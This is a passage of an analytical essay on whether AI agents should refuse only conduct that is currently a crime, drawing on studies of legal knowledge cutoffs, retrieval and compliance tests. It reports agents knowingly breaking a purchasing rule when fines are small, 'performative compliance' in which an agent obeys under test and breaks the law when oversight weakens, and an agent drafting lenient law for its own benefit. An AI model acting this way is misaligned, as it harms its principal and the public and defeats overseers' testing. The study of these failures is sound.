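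None of these passages distinguishes crimes from other breaches of the law. "Applicable laws" covers parking rules as well as murder statutes, so a developer who wanted a crime-only rule would have to write it.

The laws that the phrase covers also change over time, because a repealed law no longer applies. The developer therefore doesn't have to rewrite the specification whenever a legislature acts, but the phrase contains no information about what those laws are. An agent told to comply with applicable laws still has to learn from another source that Australia's wage theft offence began on 1 January 2025. For the Denver cannabis shop, it would also need to know which government's law to follow.

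### What models know from training

A model's training data contain little or nothing from after its knowledge cutoff, so without another source the model cannot know about later changes in the law. In *Asking For An Old Friend*, Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026) used questions about German statutes to measure how much this matters. They used another model to generate 697 questions from changes in the law, and legal experts accepted 312 of them.

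The answers to 115 of these questions depended on a change in the law after 1 November 2024, the cutoff date the researchers set for the two models they tested. In one question, a tenant sends an email in February 2025 objecting to the termination of a lease. Before 1 January 2025, the objection needed a handwritten signature, but since then an email has been enough.

The table shows the share of answers that received full marks for the outcome and for applying the right version of the law.

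| Source of the law | ChatGPT-5.1: outcome | ChatGPT-5.1: version | Claude Sonnet 3.7: outcome | Claude Sonnet 3.7: version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training alone | 40% | 14% | 24% | 5% |
| Web search | 47% | 17% | 63% | 56% |
| Retrieval filtered by date, using text similarity | 83% | 75% | 87% | 70% |
| Retrieval filtered by date, using the statute's table of contents | 83% | 73% | 83% | 71% |

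Many of the questions have a yes-or-no answer, so a model that guessed would get about half of those right. With training alone, ChatGPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 both did worse because the old rule usually leads to the wrong answer. Neither received full marks for its legal reasoning on any question. They also seldom indicated that their knowledge might be out of date, and an agent that doesn't detect this has no reason to ask a lawyer. The instructions allowed them to reply that they had too little information, but ChatGPT-5.1 never did and Claude Sonnet 3.7 did so 22 times.

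Newer models have later cutoffs, but they can still miss changes in the law made after those cutoffs. Models have also become much better at legal work. O'Keefe and colleagues note that OpenAI's o3 earned several A+ grades on law school exams in 2025, while GPT-3.5 had earned no better than a B in 2022. But a model that does well on exams can still choose the wrong version of a statute.

### Choosing between two versions it knows

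Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, tested how well models choose between old and new law, using China's Civil Code, which replaced several older statutes in 2021. A dispute that reaches court in 2023 may concern a guarantee from 2016, and the older law may still govern it. The researchers collected 51,956 civil judgments from 2022 to 2024. They gave nine models the facts and the plaintiff's claims from samples of these cases, then compared the provisions each model chose with those the court had cited.

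In their reasoning modes, all nine models scored above 0.70 out of 1 when the new law applied and below 0.25 when the old law did. Most errors came from applying the Civil Code to cases that the older law governed.

The models' errors did not come mainly from ignorance of the law. When Huang and colleagues showed them a provision and asked which statute it came from, the models answered correctly 88% to 100% of the time. They also scored above 80% on questions about when each version of a law applies. Claude Opus 4.6 still scored below 0.03 on old-law cases, however much reasoning effort it used.

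A short reminder to consider when events happened and whether the law was retroactive raised several models' scores. GPT-5.4 at high effort rose from 0.24 to 0.42, although Claude Opus 4.6 stayed below 0.15. A developer could easily add such a reminder, but even the improved scores are too low to rely on.

A preference for newer law is less harmful to an agent that acts today, since today's law usually governs what it does. The preference matters when the applicable law depends on an earlier event, as with British price-fixing agreements made before April 2014. It would also mislead a model reviewing what another agent did two years ago. A model that prefers newer law can still be out of date, because the newest law it knows may already have been replaced.

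Neither study measured how well a model can tell that conduct has become a crime or stopped being one, which a crime-only rule would require. Huang and colleagues used only civil cases, and the six statutes that Prior and colleagues used did not include Germany's criminal code.

### Retrieving the law at the moment of action

Prior and colleagues built date-filtered systems, in which a program takes the date from the question and discards every version of a provision that was not in force on that date. The model receives only the remaining versions. The two ways of searching those versions worked about equally well. When they removed the date filter for some of the questions, accuracy fell substantially.

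Ordinary web search was less reliable because it tends to return recent pages. On questions that required an older version of the law, it did significantly worse when the events were further in the past. An old page that looks current is a more serious problem for an agent acting today. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites research in which outdated documents caused models to abandon correct answers. Larger models did better if the documents stated when the old information had stopped applying.

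The current text of a law can be hard to get. Germany has no official, machine-readable database of past versions of its statutes, so Prior and colleagues relied on a privately run website. Where nobody has published an updated text, the agent would have to make one from the amending acts, which contain instructions such as "in section 4, replace 'fine' with 'imprisonment'". *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* cites a test in which language models produced exactly the right text for 50% of single amendments and only 21% of chains of amendments. Getting one word wrong could lead the agent to mistake an administrative offence for a crime.

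A perfect database of statutes would still have missed the Portuguese ruling of 2008 and British Columbia's exemption, because neither changed the text of a statute. The database also has to include judgments, exemptions and commencement orders, and it has to cover the right country. A date filter works only if the agent chooses the right date, and Huang and colleagues point out that the filter cannot determine which event in a case is legally decisive.

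Retrieval is still the best of the three methods for tracking changes. Kolt and colleagues note that some ways of building law into a system respond faster to new legislation than others, and that changes to training can cost much more than changes to a filter or a system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives). A developer can add a new offence to a database the day it takes effect. In the German test, however, the outcome was still wrong for about one question in six, and the reasoning earned full marks only about half the time.

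### How likely is it that the agent has missed a change?

A simple formula gives a rough idea of how quickly legal knowledge becomes stale. Suppose changes that matter to an agent's work arrive at an average rate of *r* a year, and its knowledge is *t* years old. The chance that it has missed at least one is:

1 − e^(−rt)

Here e is about 2.718. If there are two relevant changes a year and the agent's knowledge is one year old, the chance that it has missed at least one is 1 − e^(−2), or about 86%. The rates in this table are invented for illustration.

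| Agent's work | Relevant changes a year | Knowledge one day old | One month old | One year old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll in one city | 0.2 | 0.05% | 1.7% | 18% |
| A regulated shop | 2 | 0.5% | 15% | 86% |
| Work for businesses in many countries | 12 | 3.2% | 63% | Over 99.9% |

For an agent that relies on training, *t* is measured from the model's knowledge cutoff, not the day it goes on sale. A model with a January cutoff that goes on sale in July is half a year out of date on its first day. If the regulated shop uses it for a year from then, the chance that it has missed a change rises from 63% on the first day to 95% on the last.

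For an agent that retrieves the law, *t* is the time since the database was last updated. Checking the database every minute doesn't help if the publisher updates it once a month.

The formula assumes that changes arrive independently and at a steady rate, but legislatures often change many offences at once, as Italy did in February 2016. If the 12 changes a year in the last row came in two randomly timed batches of six, the chance of having missed a change after a month would fall from 63% to 15%, but an agent that missed one batch would be wrong about six offences.

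The formula also assumes that the agent cannot learn before its cutoff about a change that takes effect afterward. This overstates the risk for laws announced well in advance, such as the UK's failure-to-prevent-fraud offence, whose start date was public months ahead. But the formula assumes that the agent correctly applies everything from before the cutoff, which the Chinese cases contradict.

A missed change in the law leads to a wrong decision only when an order involves that change. Suppose the regulated shop's agent has missed two changes, each of which affects one order in 1,000. If it handles 200 orders a week, it will make about 21 wrong decisions a year.

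### Knowing the law and obeying it

An agent that knows the law perfectly could still break it. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) set up twelve models as a company's purchasing assistant and asked each to choose a supplier of toner cartridges. The agent's instructions included the relevant rule, which removed most of the difficulty of finding the law. The rule was a state regulation that required purchases over $1,000 to come from suppliers with an environmental certificate. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200, and the cheapest uncertified one charged $2,800.

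When the instructions only stated the requirement, ten of the twelve models always chose a certified supplier. The researchers then added that audits were unlikely and that the fine was $2,400, exactly what the company would save by breaking the rule. Compliance fell to 34% for Gemini 3 Flash and 48% for Gemma 4 31B, while five models still complied every time. A manager's requests to save money, pressure from employees and news of what had happened to other agents also caused many violations.

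Across all the experiments, compliance ranged from 43.5% to 89.5% depending on the model. Some prompts described certification as optional, so choosing an uncertified supplier was not always a breach. The comparison between the two versions of the mandatory rule is therefore more informative than the overall range.

In 96% of more than 6,000 violations, the models' stated reasoning mentioned the rule they broke. O'Keefe and colleagues' "AI henchman" would behave this way, weighing the law against its principal's interests.

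These results also expose a risk in retrieval. A statute often gives the penalty next to the prohibition, and a web search may add that prosecutions are rare. An agent that retrieves both could become less likely to obey the law. Okamoto and colleagues tested small fines, not prison sentences, so a model might respond differently to a serious crime. A developer could avoid the risk by giving the agent only the prohibition, since a crime-only rule doesn't depend on the chance of prosecution.

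Earlier evidence is similar. *EU-Agent-Bench* (2025) gave seven models harmless-looking requests that they could carry out in ways that broke EU law. The best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, obeyed the law in about 55% of runs, and the worst, Qwen 3 14B, in about 38%. Supplying the text of the regulation helped but did not guarantee compliance. The models are older and fairly small, and the test did not cover multi-step tasks. *Agentic Evaluation of Copyright Law Compliance* (2026), which tested agents on US copyright law, also found that they tend to put completing the task ahead of legal limits.

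Better test scores would not prove that an agent will obey the law in actual use. In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) warns of "performative compliance", in which an agent obeys the law when it detects a test and breaks it when oversight weakens. Okamoto and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by setting their experiment in an ordinary-looking workplace chat. Hernandez Delgado recommends testing agents, monitoring them after release, and restricting what they can do.

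One such restriction, which Kolt and colleagues include among their technical options, is a separate filter that checks each proposed action against the law before the agent can carry it out. If the filter blocks the café payroll, the agent cannot go ahead even if it thinks inspectors are unlikely to notice. But the filter needs the same current legal information as the agent and can make the same mistakes about dates and categories.

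### Tests also go out of date

Kolt and colleagues point out that both the legal resources an agent relies on and the tests of its compliance need regular updates as the law changes. This could take a lot of work. *NitiBench+* (2026), a test of legal question answering in Thailand, compared the law cited in 156,650 court decisions with the law in force on 1 September 2026. In 50.7% of the decisions, at least one cited provision had since changed.

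The same research covered 53 legal tests for language models from 19 jurisdictions. The reference answers in 44 of them cite statutes, but only nine identify the version of the statute, and none grades a model on whether it used the right version. Some newer tests do cover versions, such as *LexKairos* (2026), which tests whether models can identify when a particular version of a statute took effect and which version was in force on a given date.

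Suppose a developer wrote a test in August 2024 to check that an agent with a crime-only rule does not refuse too much. One question asks for help moving half a gram of heroin across Portland, and the answer key says the agent should help because possession is only a violation. Possession became a misdemeanour again on 1 September, so from then on an agent using the current law refuses and fails the question, while an agent using the old law passes. If the developer releases the agent with the higher score, it will be the one that helps commit the crime.

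## Is current criminal status a good enough guide, and would another rule be steadier?

In the Portland test, the right answer changed on 1 September 2024, although nobody had edited the agent's instruction. Two people who disagree about whether a crime-only rule is stable may therefore be using the word differently. One may mean that the instruction's wording never has to change, and the other that the agent responds to the same order in the same way on different dates.

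### An unchanging instruction and changing behaviour

An instruction to refuse whatever is currently a crime can stay the same while the AI agent's behaviour changes with the law. If a developer had written that instruction in January 2021, the agent's answer about carrying heroin across Portland would have changed twice by September 2024, because Oregon removed the criminal penalty and then restored it.

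A fixed list keeps the behaviour stable too, but it stops matching the law when the law changes. If the developer updates the list, both the instruction and the behaviour change. No rule can follow a changing law and keep behaviour the same, so a developer has to decide which matters more.

Steady behaviour helps businesses that plan their work around an agent and anyone who has to test one, but it is not always good. An agent in Delhi that still refused to help two men rent a flat together after the Indian Supreme Court's 2018 ruling on Section 377 would have been steady but wrong. A better standard is whether the agent's response changes when the reason for refusing changes, and otherwise stays the same.

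### The case for following the law as it changes

In early 2024 Google's Gemini image generator, which the company had tuned to show a range of people, drew racially diverse German soldiers from 1943 and refused to draw a white couple. Many critics concluded that AI companies were building their employees' politics into their products. O'Keefe and colleagues use the episode to argue that when developers restrict what an agent will do for its principal, they should look first to the law rather than to their own values. They cite a US Supreme Court opinion, according to which the framers of the Constitution divided the legislature into bodies with different electorates so that a new law would need something close to a supermajority of the people's representatives. On this view, a change in the criminal law reflects wide agreement, so an agent that adopts it is following the public.

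They also think the approach would allow more variety among agents. If the law prevented most of the serious harm, developers and users could safely build agents with very different values.

Another advantage of using the law as the target is that it updates "automatically", as Kolt and colleagues put it, when legislatures enact, amend and repeal laws and courts reinterpret them. An agent that retrieves the law can follow these changes without retraining. If the agent followed a company's own code, someone at the company would have to notice that public attitudes had changed, agree on new wording and train the model on it. Members of the public can also influence the law by writing to legislators, commenting on draft regulations and serving on juries, but few have any say in a company's code.

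Legitimacy is a stronger reason to follow an Act of Congress than to follow many of the other changes that a crime-only rule would require an agent to follow. Ministers rather than Parliament created most of the UK's new offences in 2014, and the US Justice Department announced its new approach to wage-fixing in a press release.

Respect for voters' decisions also supports following the law in general, not just criminal law. When Oregon's voters decriminalized drug possession, for example, they kept it prohibited, so an agent that still refused to help with it would have respected their decision too. A defender of the crime-only rule has to argue that legislatures use criminal status to mark conduct as serious, and that an agent needs such a mark because following every law would be too burdensome. The case for the rule then depends on how reliably criminal status indicates seriousness.

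### When the label changes but the wrong does not

Legislatures often reclassify conduct for reasons of cost, proof or enforcement. Wisconsin wanted a single procedure for traffic offences, the Netherlands wanted tougher enforcement against cartels, and Britain wanted a cartel offence that was easier to prove. None of these changes shows that lawmakers' opinion of the conduct had changed.

Hernandez Delgado argues that even the law as a whole is not a stable proxy for society's values, because laws can lag behind social change and carry the biases of dominant groups. A crime-only rule adds another source of error, because even when a prohibition matches what people think is wrong, whether it is classified as criminal may depend on how busy the courts are.

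The best reply is that an agent should not look into lawmakers' reasons. Legislators vote for the same bill for different reasons, and so do voters. An agent that asked why Oregon approved Measure 110 would have to pick one answer, and its developer's values would probably influence the choice. Hernandez Delgado similarly argues that asking an agent to follow the spirit of the law brings back the disputes about values that following the law was meant to avoid, because inferring a rule's purpose takes moral or social judgment.

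This is a good reason not to have agents guess at motives. But an agent can ignore both the motive and the label by asking only whether the law prohibits the conduct. In all three places, the law prohibited the conduct before and after the change. The objection weakens the crime-only rule more than it weakens the broader idea of law-following AI.

### When one legal change reaches every agent

In Germany, an agent under a crime-only rule can pack 30 grams of cannabis in a removal van but must refuse 31, even though the harm is almost the same. A small amendment to the limit, or one word in a judgment, could reverse the agent's duty.

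People are subject to the same laws, but they respond to changes in them gradually and unevenly. When the Indian Supreme Court revived Section 377 in December 2013, some landlords would have heard within days, some would never have heard, and some would not have cared. Ten thousand software letting agents checking the same database could all have begun refusing same-sex couples that afternoon.

O'Keefe and colleagues worry about a similar case, in which a single district judge could change how every law-following agent interprets a law. Judges would face more pressure as agents did more important work, and a mistaken ruling or one judge's unusual legal philosophy would do more harm than it does in a decentralised system. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest sending such disputes first to a panel of district judges chosen at random from around the country, modelled on the three-judge courts that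 hear certain American election cases.

An agent's own mistakes could spread in the same way. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, points out that agents which write and interpret law are likely to share a small number of underlying models, so agents that seem independent could make the same errors. This also applies to agents that only look the law up. If a popular model misread the date a law took effect, thousands of businesses could get the same wrong answer on the same day. Kolt also warns that AI systems could produce new rules faster than people can learn them. If agents follow the criminal law as it changes, a new offence could then change what they do before anyone affected had read it.

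A defender of the crime-only rule can reply that any rule with only two outcomes, help or refuse, needs a cut-off. A published date or weight is easier to predict than a company's private view of what is harmful, and Australian employers had more than a year's notice of the federal wage offence. This mostly answers the worry about statutes, but it is less convincing for court rulings that take effect at once. It also doesn't settle where the cut-off should be. A crime-only rule puts it on a line that legislatures often move while still prohibiting the conduct, as in Oregon and Australia.

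### Lobbying, drafting and choosing a convenient place

Companies already have good reasons to lobby against criminal penalties. A rule that AI agents refuse only crimes would add another, because a company's agents would carry out the conduct once it was only a civil breach. A human payroll clerk might refuse to cheat colleagues whether or not it was a crime.

Relabelling is also easier to ask for than legalization. A lobbyist for employers could hardly ask the Australian parliament to permit deliberate underpayment, but could ask it to replace prison with "proportionate civil penalties" without anyone having to defend the practice.

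A government may not need to lobby. In the United States, the president can issue interpretations of the law that bind the executive branch, a power usually delegated through the attorney general to the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether requiring government agents to follow the law would conflict with this power. If an agent had to accept such interpretations, its principal could give an order and also supply the opinion that the order was not criminal. Telling the agent to predict how a court would rule doesn't fully solve this, because some rules that bind the executive are unlikely to reach a court.

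A very capable agent that predicts court rulings might factor in the chance that a court would acquit because someone had bribed the judge or hidden the evidence, or that a president would grant a pardon. O'Keefe and colleagues say the agent must leave such possibilities out of its forecast, because they affect the outcome of a case without making the conduct legal. They compare the agent to a federal judge who must predict how a state's highest court would read state law. The judge may study that court's decisions but may not reason that one of its members is easy to bribe.

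Agents may also help to write the law. In 2023 a Brazilian city used AI to draft legislation, and the US Department of Transportation reportedly plans to use it to write regulations. Kolt imagines an agent that drafts lenient cryptocurrency rules to remove obstacles to its own transactions. Kolt and colleagues compare this to regulatory capture, where an industry gains control of its regulator. They suggest limiting the role of AI systems in lawmaking and keeping important legal decisions with people, though this would not stop a company's human lobbyists.

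Principals can also look for a convenient jurisdiction. Kolt and colleagues leave open whether legislators, courts, developers or users should decide which place's law an agent applies. Suppose two manufacturers agree on the price of a machine part they sell in Germany and the United States. If users can choose, the manufacturers could tell their agents to apply German law, which treats most price-fixing as an administrative offence rather than a crime, even when setting the American price. A developer could prevent this by telling agents to refuse any action that is a crime in any country it affects. But the strictest country would then set the rule for everyone else, and in some countries it is a crime to criticise the government.

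The reply is that lobbying is a lawful part of democracy and that executives already have a much stronger motive for it, staying out of prison. The changes in Oregon, the Netherlands and India had nothing to do with AI agents, so manipulation of this kind is still a prediction. The reply will weaken if agents take over more of the work, because decriminalizing conduct would then make more labour available for it.

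### Unjust laws

In 2014, an agent in Delhi with a crime-only rule might have had to refuse to help two men rent a flat as a couple. It would also have been free to help a police officer search hotel bookings for male couples, as long as the search was lawful. A developer can easily fix the second problem by adding more refusals, because the crime-only rule is only a minimum. Fixing the first requires an exception to that minimum, so somebody has to decide which criminal laws an agent may help people break.

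Kolt and colleagues think it is clear that a well-designed AI system will not comply with laws that support genocide, slavery or racial discrimination. They find the question harder when a law is not openly immoral, such as a tax that mainly harms a minority too politically weak to change it. They also warn that letting AI systems choose which laws to follow could undermine the equal application of the law.

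They mention the option of having agents follow international human rights law where domestic law violates it. This could have worked in Delhi. In 1994, the United Nations Human Rights Committee found that a Tasmanian law against sex between consenting men violated the right to privacy in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which India has joined. But human rights law would help less with an unwise drug law or an unfair tax.

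Agents that always obey could also make bad laws last longer. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that some disobedience is probably necessary for legal systems to develop. They cite Bart Custers, who argues in *The Right to Break the Law?* (2023) that perfect enforcement through technology impedes that development. Kolt adds that AI systems able to detect and punish every minor breach could suppress civil disobedience, and could punish people before a court has heard their challenge to a law. Refusals by agents could have a similar effect without any police. If every letting agency, bank and booking service in Delhi had used agents that refused to serve gay couples when the law condemned their relationships, fewer couples could have lived openly, and neighbours and judges would have seen less of their lives.

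The best reply is that refusing to help is different from enforcing a law. The two men could still have rented the flat without the agent, and the agent could have helped them change the law. The challenges to Section 377 and to Trinidad's offences were constitutional claims, which an agent can help draft without helping anyone commit a crime. Martin Luther King wrote in 1963 that someone who breaks an unjust law must do so openly and be willing to accept the penalty, but an AI agent cannot be jailed. A developer that let its agents ignore laws it considered unjust could also, in effect, exempt millions of users from a statute, and another developer might consider anti-discrimination law unjust.

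This reply is fairly convincing as long as people can easily do things without an agent. It would be much less convincing if landlords and banks accepted applications only through agents.

### Five other rules

A developer could use a fixed list of everything that was a crime on a chosen date, similar to the hard-coded lists that O'Keefe and colleagues reject. Such a list is easy to test, and nobody can change the agent's behaviour by lobbying for a new law. But it would miss later criminalization and decriminalization, and the choice of date would be arbitrary.

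Another option is a short list of core crimes, such as the murder, assault, extortion and theft named in the California and New York statutes. The literature offers some support for this idea, though not as a complete rule. Kolt notes that the January 2026 version of Claude's constitution does not include legal compliance among its "hard constraints". He also quotes a suggestion by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that every AI model could be required to have a constitution with a "special section that takes precedence". Kolt proposes that law could be that section. A list of four crimes would fit there and would seldom need updating, but it would leave out most illegal business conduct.

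An agent could instead refuse everything the law prohibits, whether or not it is a crime. Relabelling a prohibition as criminal or civil would then make no difference. O'Keefe and colleagues doubt that an agent should go as far as this broadest version of law-following, which would make it stricter than most people are, or than lawmakers expect them to be. O'Keefe and colleagues quote the legal philosopher Kent Greenawalt, who observed that officials adopt some rules for simplicity without expecting anyone to enforce them fully. Kolt and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that keeps to the speed limit during a medical emergency. The agent would also have to apply vague civil standards, for example to judge whether a Canadian boot manufacturer's refusal to supply a shop harms competition.

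The other two rules are constructed for comparison. One adds a harm threshold to the previous rule: the agent refuses a prohibited act only if it would probably injure other people or cost them more than A$1,000 a week in total. This rule doesn't depend on whether the act is labelled a crime, and it lets the agent help with trivial breaches. But the developer has to choose the number and decide what counts as harm, which brings back some of the value judgments that following the law was supposed to avoid. The agent would also be free to help with some important breaches. If an AI developer told it to release a new model without the transparency report that the RAISE Act requires, the agent might be unable to identify anyone who would lose money.

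The last rule is delayed updating. The agent refuses to help with conduct as soon as it becomes a crime, but when a legislature or court removes a crime, the agent keeps refusing for five years. If the crime returns before then, the agent never starts helping. The versions of the Assimilative Crimes Act from 1933 to 1940 did the opposite, adopting new state crimes late and dropping repealed ones at once. Delay protects against short-lived repeals and gives people less reason to lobby for relabelling. However, the agent also refuses people whose conduct has become lawful until the five years end.

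### How the rules compare

The table applies each rule to four orders. In Portland, the principal wants to move half a gram of heroin for personal use. In Sydney, the cafés deliberately round down their workers' hours. In Brisbane, a wholesaler tells its agent about a price-fixing agreement and orders it to charge the agreed price. In Delhi, two men want to rent a flat as a couple.

"Helps" means only that the rule does not require a refusal. The Portland column uses state law, and the Delhi column assumes that renting the flat counts as helping with the offence when there is one. The last column gives the number of times the response changes across all four cases between January 2008 and late 2026, including changes between the dates shown.

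| Rule | Portland: January 2021, March 2021, October 2024 | Sydney: December 2024, January 2025 | Brisbane: June 2008, June 2010 | Delhi: 2008, 2010, 2014, 2019 | Changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current crimes | Refuses, helps, refuses | Helps, refuses | Helps, refuses | Refuses, helps, refuses, helps | 7 |
| Crimes on 1 January 2008 | Refuses each time | Helps both times | Helps both times | Refuses each time | 0 |
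| Murder, assault, extortion and theft | Helps each time | Helps both times | Helps both times | Helps each time | 0 |
| Every legal prohibition | Refuses each time | Refuses both times | Refuses both times | Refuses, helps, refuses, helps | 3 |
| Prohibited acts above a harm threshold (constructed) | Helps each time | Refuses both times | Refuses both times | Helps each time | 0 |
| Current crimes, with repeals delayed five years (constructed) | Refuses each time | Helps, refuses | Helps, refuses | Refuses each time | 3 |

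Under the frozen list, the agent's response never changes, but its answers are arguably the worst in the table. In 2025 it would still help underpay the café workers, and in 2019 it would still refuse to help the couple in Delhi. Counting changes is therefore a poor way to choose a rule unless one also asks what caused them. Of the seven changes under the crime-only rule, four happened because a legislature or the voters reclassified conduct that stayed prohibited. All three changes under the rule of refusing everything prohibited happened in Delhi, where courts changed whether the conduct was lawful. To stay steady, that agent would have had to ignore either the 2013 ruling or the 2018 one.

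Even the core list, which names four crimes, depends on how each legislature defines them. It still permits the Sydney underpayment after that became a crime, because the new offence, which people call wage theft, is legally separate from theft. Queensland treats deliberate underpayment as stealing, so the list could have covered the same order in Brisbane.

The harm threshold does not change, but its results depend on how the developer measures harm. In Sydney, the 40 employees together lose A$2,000 a week, which is above the limit, but each loses A$50. If the company has eight cafés with five employees each, a manager could give a separate order for each café. Each order would cost workers A$250 a week, and an agent that judged them separately would carry out all eight. In Portland, the agent helps because the rule counts only harm to other people. If the developer also counted danger to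 the principal, the agent would probably refuse on all three dates, and would have the most reason to after fentanyl spread through the local supply.

The effect of delayed updating depends just as much on the length of the wait. Oregon's repeal lasted three years and seven months, so a five-year wait would have prevented any change there. With a three-year wait, the agent would have become free to help in February 2024 and would have had to refuse again that September. The total number of changes across the four cases would then have been seven, the same as with no delay.

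A longer wait helps in Portland but makes the answer in Delhi worse. Under the five-year rule, the agent ignores the 2009 ruling and does not start helping the couple until September 2023, five years after the Supreme Court decided in their favour. The wait would have had to be almost seven years to cover the period between the first two rulings in Trinidad. A developer could exempt rulings that an offence violates fundamental rights from the wait, but the agent in Delhi would then behave like one with no delay and go back to refusing in 2013.

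An agent could also combine the rules by always refusing the four core crimes and every act that wage and competition law prohibits, while following no other legal prohibitions. It would refuse in Sydney and Brisbane, help in Portland and Delhi, and never change its response in any of them. But anyone who has already seen the four cases can design a rule that does well on them. A developer choosing areas of law in 2008 would have had to guess which ones legislatures and courts were about to change.
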